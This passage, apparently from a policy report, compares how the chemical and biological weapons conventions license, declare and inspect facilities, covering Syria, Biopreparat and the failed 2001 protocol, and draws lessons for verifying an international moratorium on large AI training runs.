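| One further facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes | Yes |
| Other facilities, in any number | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes | Yes |
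| Small laboratories, in any number | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No | No |

The single small-scale facility in the United States is an army site at Edgewood, Maryland, and the British one is at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. Part VI limits both the equipment and the output of such a facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by examining the equipment, even if the production records are false.

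A state must send the OPCW a detailed description of a new facility, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before work starts there. It must also agree on inspection procedures before the facility opens. Each year the state reports what the facility made and used, and at least 90 days before the next year begins, it reports what it expects the facility to make. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with instruments between visits. At the smaller approved facilities, they also check that the quantities match the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

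### Purpose matters more than ownership

Part VI requires the state to approve these facilities but not to own them, so a government could choose a company's site as its single small-scale facility. The rules depend more on whether the work is protective than on who owns the site. A university chemist can make 50 grams of a nitrogen mustard for cancer research without approval under the convention, and the state does not have to declare the laboratory. The exemption for small laboratories excludes protective work, so an army scientist who makes 50 grams of sarin to test gas masks must do it at one of the two sites approved for that purpose.

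For small quantities, the convention is stricter with a defence laboratory than with a university or a company, probably because protective research looks so much like weapons research. A scientist who wants to know how long a mask will resist sarin has to make sarin and study how it spreads, and a rival state would be alarmed to find that happening at an undeclared site. For large quantities, the convention is stricter with companies. A drug company outside the single small-scale facility may make no more than 10 kilograms a year at one site, while the facility itself, which is usually a defence laboratory, may make a hundred times as much.

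The convention does not limit the number of small laboratories. Ten thousand of them, each making just under 100 grams, would together approach the national ceiling of one tonne. Their output counts towards that ceiling, but the OPCW receives no figures from them, so only their own government could add it up. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem by giving each country one allowance of exempt material for all its laboratories.

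A list of chemicals can also miss something dangerous. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. It is more toxic than VX, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), but it is not on Schedule 1. Anyone who uses it to kill is using a chemical weapon, since the ban covers every toxic chemical used for that purpose. But a laboratory that makes a few grams of it has none of the Schedule 1 duties. A list of forbidden AI training methods would have the same weakness if researchers found a new method that was not on it.

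### Which companies a state must declare

Most of the chemicals that concern inspectors at company sites have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Besides Schedule 1, the convention has two more schedules for such chemicals and a fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not listed in any schedule, except plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

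| Category | The state declares a plant above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

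Companies report to their government, which passes the reports to the OPCW. State-owned chemical plants have to report on the same terms. The more useful a chemical is for weapons, the lower the quantity that triggers a report and the shorter the notice given before an inspection.

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and had carried out 154 of them, in 37 countries, by 7 October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Of the 50 inspections since its previous report in July, 28 were at other chemical production facilities, 17 at Schedule 2 sites, three at Schedule 3 sites and two at Schedule 1 sites. The annual plan was 241 before the pandemic. Britain wants to return to that number, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

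Money is part of the difficulty. The OPCW's Director-General warned in October 2025 that major contributors were late with their payments and that he might have to cut inspections by November. A government that wanted weaker checks could pay late instead of arguing against them in public. A funding gap would harm an AI agency that had to watch data centres continuously sooner than it would harm the OPCW, because a forbidden run could start and finish while inspections were suspended.

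### Trade secrets and managed access

A chemical company may worry more about losing trade secrets to competitors than about complying with the convention. Inspectors come from many countries, and one of them might recognise a valuable catalyst or work out a production cost from the size of a tank. Managed access protects such secrets, as it does in nuclear inspections.

The convention describes managed access most fully in its rules for challenge inspections. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. They may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about its composition. They may also limit the inspectors to rooms they pick at random in a large building, or admit only one member of the team to a particular room. The state may not use managed access to hide a breach,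 and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts in some other way.

These techniques suit chemistry because a sample can give a yes-or-no answer. If an instrument finds no trace of a nerve agent or its by-products, the inspectors can leave without learning what the plant makes. An inspector checking whether an AI training run used a forbidden method has to examine the code, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Covering the computer screens would protect that secret but defeat the inspection. Inspectors can more easily check a run's total computation without reading the code, for example from power use, so managed access would work better for a limit on FLOP than for a ban on methods.

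The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also lets American companies sue the US government for compensation if they lose trade secrets through an inspection. The company must first present enough evidence to suggest that an inspector took or revealed the information without authority. The government then has to disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that usually protects a state from being sued. An inspector whose leak makes the government liable faces American sanctions for at least ten years. The loss of a model's training code could lead to a much larger claim than the loss of a chemical recipe, so a government might hesitate to admit inspectors if it were liable for every AI company's losses.

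### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared sites. Under Article IX of the convention, any party may also request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory or under its control, such as a company's warehouse or an army base. The requesting state has to identify the place and explain what it suspects.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the vote fails or nobody calls one, the inspection goes ahead, and the accused state has no right under the convention to refuse it. This rule is much stronger than requiring a majority to approve each inspection, because the accused state's allies would need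 to win over most of the council to block one.

The accused state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove a tank of sarin. The delay would be more harmful in an AI treaty. A cluster of 1,600 H100 chips would complete most of a 10^24 FLOP training run in five days, and an employee could copy a finished model to another country without physically removing anything from the site.

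No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force, and none has taken place. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help to clear the accused. The accuser might also expect a request in return. During the civil war in Sudan, allegations of chemical weapons use led to an exchange between states under Article IX, but the OPCW's Director-General reminded them in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to start an investigation on their own initiative.

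Syria is the hardest case for the system. It joined in 2013 and, in the Director-General's account, obstructed and deceived the OPCW until the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. States responded by setting up special missions to examine Syria's declarations and investigate attacks, rather than by using a challenge inspection. The missions identified 26 problems in the declarations, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and the OPCW had visited 20 of them in the previous year. The 200 inspections a year at chemical companies could not have uncovered what Syria was hiding at its military sites.

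Even a co-operative government can lose evidence. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The visit had to wait until the area was safe, and the OPCW asked Syria to keep the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

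### Warrants, refusals and government sites in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private premises against unreasonable searches, and Congress applied that protection to international inspectors. Officials must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a magistrate judge can issue if the convention opens the site to inspection. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause to believe the site holds evidence of a crime. The convention lets states take account of such constitutional limits on searches.

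Under the US Code, any person who wilfully blocks or delays a legally authorised inspection breaks the law. The 1998 Act defines "person" to include companies, public and private institutions, American states and foreign governments. The definition does not mention the federal government, but it ends with the vague phrase "or other entity located in the United States", which leaves it unclear whether the federal government is covered. The Republic of Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* avoids this doubt with a section headed "Act binds the Republic", much as Canada's law does.

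Under the Act, no agency may require a company to give up its constitutional rights as a condition of a government contract, so a defence firm can insist on a warrant before inspectors enter its own factory. At a laboratory on federal property, the government could normally consent to an inspection as the owner.

The Commerce Department's regulations specify the forms and deadlines companies must meet to carry out these duties. A US government "host team" accompanies the inspectors, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. The regulations do not apply to the facilities of the Defense and Energy Departments, or to those of any other agency that opts out. Those agencies report through their own channels but are still bound by the convention.

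Under the exclusion, a laboratory that an agency owns and a contractor runs also counts as a government facility, so Los Alamos does not report to the Commerce Department. A building that an agency owns but leases to a company counts as private if the company decides how to use it. This test would work well for AI because it depends on who chooses the work. The regulations also forbid companies to make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, so only government facilities may do that work in the United States. The convention does not require this restriction.

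The US Code's *National security exception* (2019) also lets the President refuse a request to inspect "any facility in the United States", whether a private factory or an army laboratory. The President need only determine that the inspection may threaten national security interests, and no court or international body has to agree.

Critics object that any other party could pass the same law. If Russia or Iran then refused a challenge inspection on national security grounds, the United States could not easily complain, and the procedure would fail in exactly the cases states designed it for. In 1997 the Senate had already approved the convention on the condition that all samples from American sites stay in the country, which set another precedent that a government with something to hide could use.

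Defenders of the clause can reply that it does not change US obligations under the convention, so a president who refused a valid inspection would still put the United States in breach. The power is also discretionary, the statute ties it to the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, and no president is known to have used it. Defenders can also argue that the Senate might not have accepted the convention without such safeguards, and that American membership mattered more than a perfect inspection rule.

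The reply is right about the law but does not address the concern that other states would copy the clause. An accused state that did so would also be in breach, but inspectors still could not see the evidence inside its building. Managed access already lets a state protect military secrets, so a power to refuse the whole inspection adds protection mainly where even partial access would be unsafe. AI laboratories working on classified networks would often claim that it was. If a moratorium let one party refuse inspections, the others would probably insist on the same right.

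### An inspection power that never came into force

The Western European Union, a defence pact of seven countries, tried to give international inspectors a direct legal route into private factories. Its Agency for the Control of Armaments began work in 1955, when West Germany was about to rearm. The agency checked that members kept their stocks of major weapons on the European mainland within agreed limits. It also checked that West Germany kept its promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

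The inspectors could examine a company's commercial documents, and arms manufacturers feared that the inspectors might misuse what they learned. Hansard (1960), the record of the British Parliament, explains that companies could not sue the agency because it was an international body with immunity from the courts. The seven governments therefore signed the Western European Union's *Convention on the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments* (1957), which would have set up a tribunal of three independent judges. A company could have asked the tribunal for compensation or for the return of documents that inspectors had wrongly taken.

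The same convention would have made the agency much stronger. If a company resisted an inspection, the agency could have asked the tribunal's president to order access. The national authorities would then have had to get the inspectors in, and no national court or official could have blocked access. Under American law, an American judge decides whether to issue a warrant, but the convention would have given that decision to an international judge.

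Article 23 allowed the convention to enter into force only after all seven signatories had ratified it. Britain ratified in 1960, West Germany in 1961, Belgium in 1962, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in 1963, and Italy in 1966. France signed but never ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States*. The date of entry into force is blank there and in the UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Agency for the Control of Armaments*. Britain's withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2011, when the Western European Union closed. The convention never came into force, so the tribunal never had jurisdiction over any case.

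The agency had to work by consent instead. In December 1959 Vice-Admiral John Hughes Hallett, a Conservative MP who reported on the agency to the union's assembly, complained that inspectors could visit factories only if governments and firms agreed (Hansard, 1959). Asking for agreement meant giving notice, although the treaty had called for checks at irregular intervals. The agency still carried out about 850 on-site checks in its first fifteen years, with a staff of around fifty. It always warned the national authorities in advance, as it acknowledged in *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments, 1971).

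A trial in French factories in spring 1958 had already shown the limits of inspecting by consent. Defence officials and factory managers prepared for the visits in great detail, and relations were friendly. But the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments thought they were friendly because it had accepted limits on the inspection, according to a summary of its *Report on the inspection exercise in factories in France in spring 1958* (1958). The agency wanted to make sure that nobody could declare parts of a factory secret during real inspections.

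Governments protected their own sites more firmly than their companies' sites. France refused to open its nuclear facilities. Britain's home territory lay outside the agency's area, and it also refused visits to its weapons depots on the continent by classifying them as NATO facilities, according to *Armaments control*, a history from the European research centre CVCE. The agency had been set up mainly because of fears about Germany, but France and Britain gave it more trouble. The practical lesson for an AI treaty concerns Article 23. If inspectors' access to private laboratories depends on a second agreement that every party must ratify, a single government can block that access for decades without leaving the treaty. The main text should include both the power of entry and the companies' right to compensation.

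### A licensed AI laboratory and a minimum size of run

The closest AI equivalent of the single small-scale facility would be one site in each country where the government could approve training above the general limit, perhaps to study how dangerous models behave and how to defend against them. The treaty could limit the number of chips and the speed of the cables, as Part VI limits the size of reaction vessels. The state would describe the site 180 days before it opened, report the training runs planned for the coming year, and accept regular inspection.

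Each government would have to choose its site. If it chose a company, that company would gain a legal monopoly on the most advanced work in the country, and its rivals would object. If it chose a weapons laboratory, other states would suspect that the research was not purely defensive. Chemical companies had little reason to compete for this role because almost nobody can earn money from sarin, whereas AI companies earn billions from frontier models.

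The one-tonne ceiling is also hard to adapt to AI. It works for chemical weapons because an arsenal requires large quantities, so a small stock poses a limited danger. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, an annual ceiling on the total FLOP at the licensed site would not be enough, and the treaty would also have to limit each run and strictly control copies of the model. Part VI's rules on transfers are a useful precedent for controlling copies. A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party, must normally give 30 days' notice, and must account for each shipment, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Models would be harder to account for, because removing sarin from a laboratory reduces its stock, while stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place.

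The threshold of 10^22 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues resembles the 100-gram limit for small laboratories, but it applies to each training run, while the chemical limit applies to a whole year's output. A laboratory with sixteen H100 chips could do around fifty runs just below the AI threshold every year without approval. An annual limit of 10^22 FLOP would allow about one such run, but it would also shut down a great deal of harmless research, because most small runs produce separate models that can't simply be combined. A narrower rule could count runs together only when each one continues training the model from the last.

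An AI treaty could copy the exclusion of protective work more directly. A university could train a small model without telling anyone, but an army that wanted to study dangerous AI would have to use its licensed site, even for a run far below 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors might struggle to tell what a small model was for, since the same run could serve a hospital or a weapons programme. The treaty could avoid that problem by applying the rule to every run a defence or intelligence agency orders or pays for, wherever it takes place.

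## Biological weapons: a ban that turns on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975 and now binding on 189 states, defines what it bans by its purpose, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention relies heavily on lists and quantities. Under Article I, as UNODA sets it out, states may not make or keep microbes or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work means preventing disease, for example with vaccines. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

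### How the purpose test works

Suppose a scientist grows plague bacteria that resist the usual antibiotics. She has a protective justification if she wants to find a drug that still works and grows only enough for her tests. If she intends to fill a bomb, the same culture is illegal from the start. Quantity can indicate the purpose in extreme cases, since testing a vaccine doesn't require a tonne of anthrax spores. In a small laboratory, an outsider has to infer the purpose from the equipment, the secrecy and the source of funding.

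The test applies to every owner, so an army laboratory and a drug company both need a peaceful or protective reason for what they hold. Article IV makes the state responsible for preventing violations by others. In practice, an army can always claim to be preparing a defence against someone else's weapons.

Article I also avoids the main weakness of a list, which must be updated to cover new agents. The convention's member states meet about every five years to review it. A declaration reprinted for the BWC Seventh Review Conference applies Article I to all natural and artificial agents, whether they affect people, animals or plants. The ban therefore covered genetically engineered agents without an amendment.

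The ban is harder to apply to research, because Article I forbids states to "develop" biological weapons but does not mention research or define where research ends and development begins. Some experiments, such as making a flu virus spread more easily, are dangerous even when their purpose is peaceful. The convention permits them, and governments have dealt with them by other means, including pausing research funding.

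The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it may ask for consultations under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

An AI moratorium based on purpose would let a defence ministry train a dangerous model to learn how to defend against it. Counting the FLOP would not reveal whether the ministry had another use in mind. Scher and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by presuming a forbidden purpose whenever a training run exceeds the compute limit.

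### Biopreparat's civilian cover

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries (the governments that keep the official copies), began building the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time it signed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and attributes it largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov reportedly thought the party would refuse money for ten new drugs but give full support to one weapon. The official papers are still secret, so this account relies on defectors, memoirs and interviews.

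Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but Soviet officials seem not to have believed him. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet scientists later told interviewers that the KGB had assured them the American work was continuing. Zilinskas says a version of this suspicion still circulates in Russia, in which Washington closed its government laboratories and moved the projects to universities and companies. Because the ban had no inspectors and depended on the purpose of the work, the United States had no simple way to disprove the suspicion.

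The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1973 as a civilian cover for its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat was officially a pharmaceutical agency, and it did make medicines and vaccines, but the defence ministry directed its secret work. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, the agency's former first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. FAS's *Biological Weapons* reports that about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures or antidotes. It estimates that the whole Soviet programme, civilian and military, employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, but other estimates put Biopreparat alone at 30,000 to 40,000.

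The institutes specialised. Scientists at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria such as those that cause plague, anthrax and tularaemia, and bred strains that resisted several antibiotics. They also engineered bacteria to produce peptides, small molecules that can disturb the body's signals. Koltsovo in Siberia handled viruses, including smallpox and Marburg. An institute in Leningrad studied how to turn cultures into stable powders. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat built a plant that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production cycle. Zilinskas reports that the research programme on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and the one on weapons against crops and livestock was code-named Ekology.

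South Africa's Project Coast hid military work in companies that looked private. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat was openly a state body but hid its connection with the army. A rule that opened "civilian" laboratories to inspection would have covered Biopreparat but not the defence ministry's own institutes. These belonged to the core of the programme, and foreign inspectors have never seen inside them.

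### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from one of those military sites, in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a plausible story because people can catch anthrax from infected animals. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and got the same answer. Neither the United States nor any international body could inspect the site.

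Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and colleagues investigated in the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. This ruled out meat as the cause but did not prove a breach of Article I. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test vaccines, and the team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths. Proving that the Soviet Union had broken the convention therefore required showing what the spores were for.

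Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and supplied much of the explanation. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, ordered an end to the offensive programme and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to Zilinskas, after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials retracted the admission and claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

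### Visits to laboratories in three countries

American and British teams had already entered four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, at Gorbachev's invitation. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Diplomats spent so long negotiating the terms that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming there was a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that a milling machine was for grinding salt.

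The Soviet government wanted visits in return. In December 1991 its team went to four American sites. Three were government facilities that had been part of the old offensive programme. The fourth, in Pennsylvania, belonged to the Salk Institute, a private contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces. The team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had kept a weapons capability in reserve.

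In September 1992 the three governments tried to make the visits routine. Russia reported in their joint statement that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Russia agreed to open any non-military site at any time. For military sites, the three governments promised only to set up working groups to consider mutual inspections.

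The visits to Russia took place in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the four sites, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams found signs of weapons work after 1975, including hardened production buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. They found no weapons. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia limited the visits to the legal boundary of each site and offered access to the neighbours only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. Inspectors under an AI treaty could face the same tactic at a data centre with several tenants, so the treaty should define a site by its physical extent and network connections.

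Russian teams then made four return visits. They went to three company sites (Pfizer's at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, and Evans Medical's in Liverpool) and to the US Department of Agriculture's animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York. At Vigo they found the remains of a plant that the US government had built in the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

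Evans Medical had an easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from Foreign Office and defence ministry advisers, the company gave the visitors access and satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had nothing to hide.

Kelly noticed that the visits surprised companies more than governments. Russia's state institutes were clearly ready despite the short notice, whereas Pfizer had 48 hours to prepare and no experience of foreign inspectors. The burden therefore fell heavily on private firms that nobody had much reason to suspect. Kelly believed that the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a permanent inspection system.

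Talks on military sites soon failed. A British minister told the UK Parliament that officials met twice in 1994 to discuss matters including "rules of the road" for those visits. The rules would have limited each visit to two days, required all sides to agree on its aims, and kept visitors out of neighbouring buildings. The United States and Britain described their own past weapons programmes in confidence, but Russia's account in return fell well short of what they expected. The negotiators found no way to deal with relevant sites in other countries. By then the Western governments had other business with Russia that looked easier to settle. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart and got no reply.

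American and British inspectors never entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement. They learned a lot about Biopreparat, but Kelly considered it peripheral to the Soviet programme, so even finding no weapons work there would not have shown that the programme had ended. An AI agreement that opened commercial data centres first and left military ones for later talks could easily end the same way, with no inspections of military sites.

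### Which sites the draft protocol would have covered

A separate negotiation aimed to give the convention an inspection system for all its members. The Ad Hoc Group met from 1995, and by 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had replaced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages with a compromise of 218 pages. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, name the kinds of facility that a state would have declared:

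| Kind of facility | Usual owners |
|---|---|
| Biological defence | Defence ministries and their contractors |
| Maximum containment, for the deadliest pathogens | Mostly government health and defence agencies |
| High containment | Agencies, universities and companies |
| Plant pathogen containment | Agriculture ministries and universities |
| Work with listed agents and toxins | Any of these |
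| Production | Drug companies and state vaccine institutes |

An international body would have chosen declared sites at random for "transparency visits". Up to four visitors would have come for at most two days, and no country would have received more than seven such visits a year. In a country with 100 declared sites, each site would have received a visit about every fourteen years. Pearson and colleagues assumed that there would be 2,500 declared sites worldwide and about 90 visits a year, covering 3.6 per cent of the sites. There were also procedures for clarifying doubtful declarations and for investigating a suspected breach.

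The United States wanted states to fully declare only their larger biodefence facilities and merely list the smaller ones, which would be exempt from follow-up visits. Tóth's text made concessions to that demand. At American request, it also reduced the number of production facilities that states would have had to declare and open to follow-up, and it contained many protections for commercial secrets.

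### The American rejection and its critics

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had endorsed the text as a basis for agreement. The Acronym Institute reported that some delegates suspected a few of these states of endorsing it to look good, at little risk, because they expected the United States to refuse.

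The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) begins by arguing that the right sites would be hard to find, because almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, which opened, closed and moved all the time. A chemical weapons plant needs special equipment to handle corrosive ingredients, so an undeclared one looks suspicious, but biological weapons work has no equivalent sign. The protocol's visits would therefore reach a small sample of an incomplete list, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

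Mahley's second concern was biodefence. The United States had described the largest programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. A full declaration of its defences might show an enemy where they were weak. Allowing exclusions would protect American secrets, but a cheat could use the same exclusions to hide weapons work.

Mahley also feared that companies would lose commercial secrets. The size of a fermenter can reveal how much of a drug a firm expects to sell, and the layout of a production line can reveal why it is cheaper than a competitor's. A company might have to cover up so much that it looked guilty, or spend heavily to refute a false accusation. He also objected to some other governments' positions. One delegation wanted to remove the references to commercial secrets, and some states wanted existing export controls to end for members of the protocol.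 Agreement was therefore uncertain even without the American refusal.

Graham Pearson, who had previously run Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and his colleagues answered him point by point. They replied that the group had chosen the most relevant categories rather than a random sample, and that the visits were meant to build confidence in declarations, not to catch cheats. A cheat who used a declared site would still have to worry about being found out. The protocol expressly protected the right to do defensive research and did not require a state to reveal its vulnerabilities. Other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted it.

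There was good evidence that inspections could protect commercial secrets. Governments had reported eleven sets of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, nine to industrial or pharmaceutical facilities and two to biodefence sites. These posed little risk to sensitive information. The US Food and Drug Administration already carried out about 22,000 inspections a year. In September 2000, Mahley himself had told Congress that chemical inspections had not cost the United States its military or commercial secrets, and that he expected the same protection under a biological protocol.

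The protocol's supporters argued more convincingly that visits would not expose trade secrets than that they would detect weapons work. A practice visit by a friendly government is easier than a visit by a rival, but seven short visits a year would hardly have threatened the American drug industry. But the teams at Obolensk in 1991 could not get into every room, even with a defector's description of the building. Four inspectors with two days and no such information would probably have found less. The protocol might still have helped by making a false declaration a clear breach, which inspectors can prove more easily than a hostile purpose.

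The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. On the last day of the December review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other parties suspended the meeting for a year.

### A bomb, a factory and a strain of anthrax

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects:

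- In Clear Vision, the CIA had a contractor build and test a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. It made harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

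American officials argued that all three were defensive and therefore lawful. That argument is easiest to accept for the factory, because its product was harmless, and for the anthrax strain if scientists made only enough to test the vaccine.

The CIA's model bomblet is the hardest case. The first paragraph of Article I, which covers germs and toxins, allows them for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." The second paragraph, which covers weapons and means of delivery, makes no such exception, so critics concluded that a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. Defenders could reply that the second paragraph covers only devices "designed" for hostile use, and that the CIA designed its model to measure a threat. The model also lacked a fuse and other working parts. Officials in the Clinton administration disagreed about whether the project was legal.

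The defenders' reading is possible, but it would be hard to accept if every state adopted it, because any government could then build a bomb, test it in secret and call it a study of the enemy. If inspectors had found the same three projects in Iran, the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the convention. In either country, it would not have mattered who owned the laboratory. Battelle, a private body and one of the founders of the contractor at Los Alamos, worked on the bomblet and was to produce the anthrax at its laboratory in Ohio. It was acting on the government's orders, so the state would have been responsible for any breach.

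Secrecy made the projects look worse, because a state that wants others to believe its purpose is defensive has to show them some evidence, and the United States had shown none. Rissanen, writing for VERTIC, cites diplomatic sources who told her that the United States had left the work out of its annual declarations. The New York Times reported that officials gave the need to keep such projects secret as one reason for rejecting the protocol.

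A government laboratory that trained a model to find weaknesses in power grids could also claim that its work was defensive. If a moratorium allowed such work, it should at least require the state to declare each project before it starts, so that any secret project would be a breach whatever its purpose.

### The yearly forms

The declarations that Rissanen mentions are confidence-building measures, a set of forms that the parties agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. States make a political commitment to return them by 15 April each year, but the convention does not legally require it. The forms ask about maximum-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes, and both government and private factories that make human vaccines.

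In the section on biodefence, a state should report whether any of its programme takes place under contract in industry, universities or other non-defence facilities. If so, it should give the contractors' share of the total budget and summarise their work. In another part, it should give details of each facility, government or private, that devotes a substantial part of its resources to the programme, including its location, floor area, staff and funding.

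The form therefore covers private laboratories that the defence ministry funds, much as the nuclear protocol covers research that a state funds. Its main gap comes from the word "substantial", because a large drug company with one small defence contract might appear only as part of a percentage, not by name. An AI register could close that gap by listing every training run that a defence or intelligence agency pays for, along with the name of the operator.

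Nobody checks the answers states give on these forms. Kelly thought the form on past programmes asked for too little to show whether a state had disarmed, because it covers only research and development after 1946. For many years fewer than half the parties sent in any forms. The share passed half in the early 2020s, when roughly 100 of more than 180 parties responded each year. A state can still ignore the request without breaking the convention. Some governments publish their forms, while others let only fellow parties see them. Pearson and colleagues called the responses "variable and patchy".

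### The talks in 2026

For two decades after 2001, the parties met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and national laws. The group decides by consensus, so its members cannot force a result on one another. The 1994 mandate for the protocol still formally exists. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the new talks neither replace nor change it.

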